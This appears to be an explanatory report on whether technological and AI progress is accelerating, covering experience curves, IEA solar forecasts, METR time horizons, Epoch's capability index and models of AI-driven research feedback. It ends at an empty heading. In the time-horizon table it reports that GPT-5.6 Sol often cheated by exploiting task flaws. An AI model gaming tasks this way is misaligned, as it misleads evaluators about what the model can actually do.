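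Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a fully formalised proof. Crop breeders still have to wait for plants to grow, and medical researchers have to follow patients to see whether a treatment prevents deaths. A theorem also adds nothing to TFP until someone uses it to produce something better or more cheaply. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that AI can reverse falling research productivity where ideas are the main constraint, but much weaker evidence that it will soon do so in farming or medicine.

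## Do individual technologies improve at a rising rate?

Productivity figures average over a whole economy, so their growth can slow while some technologies improve quickly. Forecasts for a single technology usually rely on one of two rules about its cost.

*Moore's law*, in its general form, says that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Gordon Moore's original observation in 1965 was only about the number of components on a chip. *Wright's law*, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

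Y = aX^b

Here *Y* is the unit cost after *X* units, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is negative. The learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls each time *X* doubles, is 1 − 2^b, so *b* = −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Engineers still use the formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to fusion plant parts that manufacturers could mass-produce.

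Moore's law implies that technology improves with time, whatever anyone does, while Wright's law implies that production drives the improvement, so large orders speed it up and a collapse in orders stops it.

Yet the two laws usually give almost the same forecast, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows by 40% a year and the learning rate is 20%. Cumulative production then doubles about every two years, and cost falls by a steady 10% or so a year, as it would under Moore's law. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If it dropped to 15% a year, Wright's law would predict that cost falls by about 4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

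*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies by "hindcasting", which means fitting each law to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts for the following years with what happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law came close because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found the two laws similarly accurate across 51 products, even though its Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for future production. A forecaster would have to predict those figures too, so Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting a date.

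Neither law by itself implies acceleration. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a larger percentage each year only if cumulative production also grows by a larger percentage each year.

### Steady trends with large errors

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) restates Moore's law as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock that raises cost in one year also raises the expected cost in every later year.

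They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The other 53 improved at very different rates. The table gives some of the estimated rates as yearly percentages.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 years |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 4 years |
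| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 23 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | about 60 years |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | about 115 years |

All of these are exponential trends, so knowing that a technology improves exponentially says very little about when it will reach a target.

Two of Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that rates of improvement were fairly steady. Their forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, whereas older data would tend to mislead if rates were rising. At horizons of more than 11 years, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, while acceleration would have made them fall faster. This second result is weaker because few of the records are long enough to test such forecasts.

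A steady trend can still give a very uncertain date. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical forecast error after 20 years is about nine times the error after one.

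Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their parameters imply a median price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. An error of one standard deviation in the 2030 price equals about ten years of progress at solar's average pace, so a forecaster who is right about the trend could easily miss the date of a price target by a decade.

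### Information technology over a century

The best evidence of acceleration comes from information technology. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied storage, bandwidth and computing speed, both in absolute terms and relative to cost, giving six series. Five of them begin in the 19th century. The paper fitted a flexible curve that includes exponential growth as a special case. It rejected a constant growth rate in all six series and found that doubling times had become shorter.

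This is strong evidence that information technology improved faster late in the period than early in it, but it does not show that the rate is still rising. A hyperbola fitted the data well, but so did two exponentials joined at a single break. The two-part curve scored slightly better in five of the six series, even with a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which curve is right. If the two-part curve is right, information technology accelerated once and then improved at a constant rate. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break in computing around the Second World War.

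Nagy and colleagues also caution that curves fitted to past data may not predict the future. The end dates of their hyperbolas were too uncertain to mean anything.

Each of their series tracks a function, such as storage, rather than an individual technology. The storage series runs from punched cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks, so some of the acceleration may come from replacing one technology with another. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant exponential rate may be a reasonable approximation for computers over periods of up to about 50 years. Their steady trends, most of which cover less than 40 years, would then be consistent with acceleration over a century.

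### How S-curves add up to an exponential

As Kurzweil argued, successive S-curves can add up to a long exponential. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found this pattern in the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Exponentials fitted to the data gave a doubling time of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards, but a series of six S-curves fitted better. In each S-curve, density rose about tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, so the S-curves average out to the later exponential.

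A series of new methods produces steady exponential growth only if they arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies performance by a similar factor. For growth to accelerate, the improvements must become larger, faster or more frequent. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil expects each method's S-curve to be steeper than the one before. The six waves of improvement in chips do not show this pattern. They took 6.1, 5.5, 7.5, 5.3, 4.9 and 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level, so the last was the slowest. However, Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as a single method, so these figures do not test his claim about the longer sequence from mechanical calculators onwards.

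Because capabilities improve in steps, recent data are also a poor guide to the trend. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracks 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using records of 1.74 million electronic components. It counts a year as a substantial advance if the best products improved by more than about 26%. About 78% of the bursts of substantial advance lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, 79% of the improvement came in the first year on average. Recent data therefore provide only weak evidence of a ceiling after a few flat years, or of acceleration after one year of large gains.

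Sometimes no new S-curve follows the last one. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, each replacing the last as it neared its limits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the final generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was not enough economic or political will to develop anything better. An engineer might have calculated that limit in advance, but predicting that nobody would pay for a successor required a judgement about economics and politics that could not come from extending the curve.

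### Solar power and the ceiling that kept moving

Forecasters can just as easily expect a plateau too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes long-range projections each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. For two decades, these repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off.

*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's journalism site Unearthed, compared the 2002–2010 editions with the 2015 outcome. Business Insider reported the 2016 projection, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the one for 2018. The figures are for capacity added per year, in gigawatts (GW).

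| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | about 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2016 | about 50 GW a year, levelling off from 2017 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018, main scenario | steady decline to 90 GW in 2035 | 634–698 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 634–698 GW in 2025 |

The outcome for 2025 is a range because counts differ. The IEA's forecasters put it at 634 GW. IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026), from a research programme linked to the agency, gives about 698 GW, of which 90 GW is based on expert estimates.

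*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how each edition raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then kept the projected trend flat. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand from 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate, but its solar projections were far too low.

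Wright's law may help explain why the error was so large. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra production makes panels cheaper still. A projection that holds yearly production flat leaves out this loop.

The IEA's defence is that its scenarios explore what would follow from particular policies, and that none "should be viewed as a forecast" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). That is fair for the *Outlook*, but the agency's medium-term market reports did make forecasts and had the same bias. According to Carbon Brief, one of these reports forecast that additions of all renewables would fall from 153 GW in 2015 to 134 GW in 2017. Solar and onshore wind alone added 141 GW in 2017.

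After its 2018 *Outlook*, the IEA explained why it doubted that solar would keep growing exponentially in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Yearly additions had been growing by 27% a year. If that continued, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, far beyond governments' plans. The IEA warned that without stronger policies the market "may stagnate or decline". Growth of 27% a year implies additions of about 656 GW in 2025, which is between the two counts of actual additions. Actual growth was uneven, with pv magazine reporting increases of 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

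Yearly solar additions grew at about the same average rate after 2017 as in the five years before. Solar power far exceeded the official projections through ordinary exponential growth, without a rise in its growth rate.

The IEA expects additions to fall to 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade, according to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. Continued growth of 27% would have given about 830 GW. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes the fall to a reform in China, where developers must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments, and to a glut of midday power in many countries. The IEA's earlier essay had described the second problem: as solar's share of electricity rises, each extra panel produces power at hours when it is already plentiful, so its output is worth less. The agency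 had identified a real constraint on growth, but its projections had growth stopping about eight years too early, at less than a sixth of the volume.

The IEA now expects the world to add 632 GW of solar in 2030, which is again close to the latest annual figure. Its record is a reason to doubt that additions will level off there, but people who extend trends have also made large errors. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario, supplying 18% of primary energy takes 15,500 GW of panels, and the world had just under 3,000 GW at the end of 2025.

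For most technologies, the record supports a forecast of steady exponential improvement at the technology's own past rate, with a wide margin of error. Rates differ so much that a trend in transistors is little help in forecasting wind turbines. Forecasts that assume a rising rate have much less precedent. The main examples of a rising rate are a few functions of information technology, tracked for a century or more, and even there the rate may have jumped only once.

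## Has AI progress itself sped up?

Most AI benchmarks do not last long enough to show whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the best systems tend to approach the maximum score within one to three years. The two best-known measures that last longer are the group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### What one point and one doubling mean

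The ECI combines many benchmarks, 37 by the count in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from the spring of 2026. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that puts students on one scale even if they answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same kind. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

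σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure estimates all three together from the models' results.

The scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Like Elo points in chess, each extra point on this kind of index multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, so when scores rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially.

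The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time that human professionals take to complete a task. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR plots it on a logarithmic axis.

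A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. METR's contractors come to each task without any background, as a new hire would. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

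### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four metrics for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each. The table shows what each curve would mean for the time horizon.

| Curve | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant doubling time |
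| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two constant doubling times, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | One change of doubling time, at whatever date fits best, or none |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Doubling time shortens, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Doublings per year rise by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | Doublings per year rise, at a pace set by the exponent |
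| Exponential | Doublings per year rise by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | The horizon becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasting, as in the tests of Moore's and Wright's laws. After each round of forecasts, it moved the cutoff date forward by one model and fitted the curves again. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI reached similar conclusions with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the numbered releases of three leading companies.

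Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best curve was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth metric, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

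Epoch AI cautions that the division between the two kinds of model isn't clean. Within a few months, AI companies began to use more computing power per answer, train models to produce reasoning, and rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The study is therefore better evidence of when progress sped up than of why. The two lines were also fitted in hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models that did not yet exist.

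The main limitation for forecasting is that several curves with a continuously rising rate fit the data nearly as well. The study is therefore evidence that progress is faster than before, but it cannot show whether the rate rose once or is still rising. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a century of data on information technology.

Even a single increase in the pace of AI progress can greatly change the timing of a forecast. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 3.3 years at the slower pace and 1.4 years at the faster one.

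### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR's doubling times are also shorter in more recent periods. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compares estimates from METR's original 170 tasks with estimates from an expanded set of 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Yearly growth, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
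| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure since 2019 for the expanded tasks uses the old estimates for the earliest models. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures, so the exact values are slightly out of date.

Forecasts depend heavily on the period used to measure the pace of progress. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, is 4.9 doublings longer. Models would reach it in July 2028 at the pace since 2019, but in February 2027 at the pace since 2024.

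The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The expanded set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made recent progress look faster. But the doubling time had already become much shorter on the original tasks, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration.

In 2026, AI systems became too capable for the test to measure well. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

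| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos come from The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing the work. If METR had counted the cheating as success, its estimate would have exceeded 270 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model.

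In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, a little slower than the 89 days in METR's January estimate for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026.

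The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which would affect it.

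### A second speed-up in 2026?

After the first results for Mythos in spring 2026, Todd asked whether another acceleration had begun. Outside estimates placed the model on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index (ECI). On Anthropic's version of the index, which probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases also beat the ECI trend.

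A straight line through the record ECI scores from September 2024 to June 2026 passes within a point of the score of Claude Fable 5, released in June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about two points below the line. In November, however, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The line gives about 168 for that date, so the new record came about five months ahead of trend.

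That is too little to establish a new trend. The 90% intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 extend about three points on either side of their estimates, and two models released in the same month are weak evidence of a lasting change. Other evidence covers one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the cause is uncertain.

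### The case for an S-curve

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's earlier data, and their fit points to a slowdown instead. It covers 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and places the inflection point on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Much of that advantage comes from the scale on which Ge and colleagues measured errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate that is half the true value counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon itself. METR originally estimated the horizon at 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that is ten times too low for GPT-4 adds 24 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that is 10% too low for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds 299.

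The latest models therefore have the most influence on the fit. From September 2024 to November 2025, their horizons rose roughly in a straight line on a linear axis. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection point, so the best fit puts that point in the middle of the period.

The logarithmic scale seems better suited to these data because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. The interval runs from about half the estimate to twice the estimate for both GPT-4 (2.5 to 10.3 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (81 to 411 minutes). A fit based on squared errors in minutes would give the most weight to the models with the widest intervals in minutes.

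Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Each component follows its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, fast growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

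Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their model with any number of equally spaced components, growth slows as each component passes its inflection point, and the total levels off after the last one. The fitted model has two components, so its eventual plateau is an assumption. They acknowledge that progress in their model will plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", and leave others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. They also say that multiplying the components needs much more validation.

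The errors that Ge and colleagues report are not a fair test of the growth laws either. When they replaced the two S-curves in their model with exponentials, the mean squared error rose to 2,875, over eight times that of METR's simple exponential. The simple exponential is that model with the reasoning term set to zero, so the larger model could have matched it. It did worse because they fitted it to success on individual tasks but scored it on horizons. They acknowledge that comparing models fitted in such different ways is unfair.

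### What later models did to the forecast

The best models around the inflection point in June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the simple S-curve implies a ceiling of about twice that, or 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though its interval started at 110. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimate of about 12 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks the forecast first in a "Hall of Fame" of slowdowns that people predicted too early.

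The two-component model took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a measured time horizon of around 40 hours, or about a working week. Cotra had calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, so progress had been faster than even the exponential that Ge and colleagues considered doubtful. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but a horizon this long is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

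Forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that allowed for a faster recent trend. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its original claim, that the data could not rule out a plateau, was easier to defend. Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning drove much of the recent improvement, but they disagree about whether reasoning started a lasting faster trend or gave a temporary boost. The evidence up to November 2026 favours the faster trend, but does not show how long it will last.

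### Equal multiples and unequal gains

Another criticism is that METR's method assumes every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line.

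The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks held out of the fit, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from systems of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

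The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Small gains in ability over that stretch could have produced large gains in task length, creating a false acceleration. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore tracks ability on its tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are questionable, and the steeper slope since 2024 is not just a product of the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

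Their result matters more for forecasts about longer tasks. The longest tasks they studied take about 30 hours, and the relationship may not stay straight beyond that. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult for AI than a week-long one, horizons could rise sharply while ability improves at its usual pace. Horizons could also stall while ability keeps rising, if difficulty rises faster with task length beyond that range.

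Todd reports that many people expect the first outcome, because they think an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on the essay objected that people do not work this way, because a junior developer who can handle multiweek tasks is not as good as a senior one at planning and guiding a huge project. Either view could be right about AI, and measuring the difficulty of month-long tasks would be a better way to find out than extending the existing line.

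### Beyond coding and mathematics

The three metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Progress may not have sped up as much where success is harder to check.

WeirdML is a limited test of this. It is also a coding benchmark, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these constraints. However, the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change in the rate.

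METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success, on video understanding and on a broad range of tasks from the economy. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than scoring it automatically.

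The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

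These are single measurements from late 2026, so they show the level of performance but not how fast it is improving. Judgement could be improving as fast as coding from a lower starting point, or much more slowly. Researchers will need to repeat the same tasks with later models to find out.

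## Is AI speeding up its own development, and could that compound?

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and search for better training methods, so each improvement in AI may bring the next one sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined the extreme case, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

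Better AI does more research, which can speed up AI development. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research. Progress keeps speeding up only if the amount of research AI does grows faster than the amount each improvement takes.

### From Good's machine to an equation

Economists already had an equation for this. Charles Jones, who later worked with Bloom on falling research productivity, proposed it in 1995. In the notation of Ord, it is

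dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers are different because better software increases their number. Let *A* be the computational efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power that runs it. Research labour is then *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

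dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays constant, this is the general growth equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, or in other words when the returns ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent itself, which passes 1 at the same point.)

Suppose AI doubles in efficiency. The same computers now do the work of twice as many researchers, which raises their combined output by a factor of 2^λ. But the next doubling requires 2^β times as much output. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

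If efficiency first doubles in a year, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 7.5 years, and the curve diverges after about 15. If λ is 0.4, *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 13.9 years. Growth in the second case never diverges, but it still multiplies efficiency about a thousandfold in less than twice the time.

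This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true anywhere.

### How large is *r*?

Past data can give a rough estimate of *r*. When a technology improves at a steady exponential rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of research. In the equation, this means λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

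Estimates of *r* vary widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found that chip density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. For the whole US economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while total factor productivity rose about 3.5-fold, which gives an *r* of about a third if researchers never duplicated one another's work.

For AI software, a rough calculation gives a value close to 1, where small errors matter most. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and METR's Thomas Kwa puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models software progress as proportional to

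labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If research staff grew by 50% a year, the combined input roughly doubled each year. More efficient AI adds labour but no experiment compute, so only the labour part feeds back. That makes *r* about 0.84. If staff grew by 20% a year instead, *r* would be 1.02.

So a modest change in one guess about hiring changes the estimate from no explosion to an explosion. The exponents that Li and colleagues considered plausible for AI research also fall on both sides of the threshold. The estimate has other weaknesses that better hiring data would not fix. The historical figures describe research by people, and thousands of copies of one AI system may duplicate each other's work more than people do. *r* could also fall below 1 once the easier ideas have been found.

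### The time around the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a better AI system helps only after engineers have trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of each cycle of improvement the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

For example, if dA/dt = A², with *A* starting at 1 and time measured in years, *A* diverges after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive all at once at the end of each year, *A* becomes A + A² each time, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. It passes 1,000 after four years and a million after five, but it is finite at every date. If a quarter of a year's gain arrives every three months, *A* passes 1,000 after two years and a million three months later.

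Growth in both versions is superexponential but stays finite over any finite period, because only finitely many trips around the loop fit into that period and each adds a finite amount. Reaching infinity in a finite time would take infinitely many trips, so the time per trip would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Halving the time on every trip is fast enough, but shortening it to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first trip's time is not.

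Ord proves that if the time per loop shrinks fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and even adding the same amount on every loop makes the level infinite in a finite time. Shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee this. If every loop takes six months but the level is multiplied by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, but the level remains finite at every date.

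The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built a model in 1985 in which generation times shrink to zero. AIs do the research that doubles computer speed, and they run on the faster computers, so each doubling halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if factories need at least three months to produce new chips, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes three months. Growth is then exponential rather than faster, and a millionfold gain takes about 7.75 years instead of just under four.

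Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore considers the default for an AI research loop to be superexponential growth that doesn't become infinite at a finite date, which earlier modelers had treated as a curiosity. This is a good reason to distrust the date at which a hyperbolic model diverges, but it gives little reassurance that growth will be slow. In the quarterly example, the level rises from 111 to 2.6 million in six months.

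### METR's assessment of Anthropic

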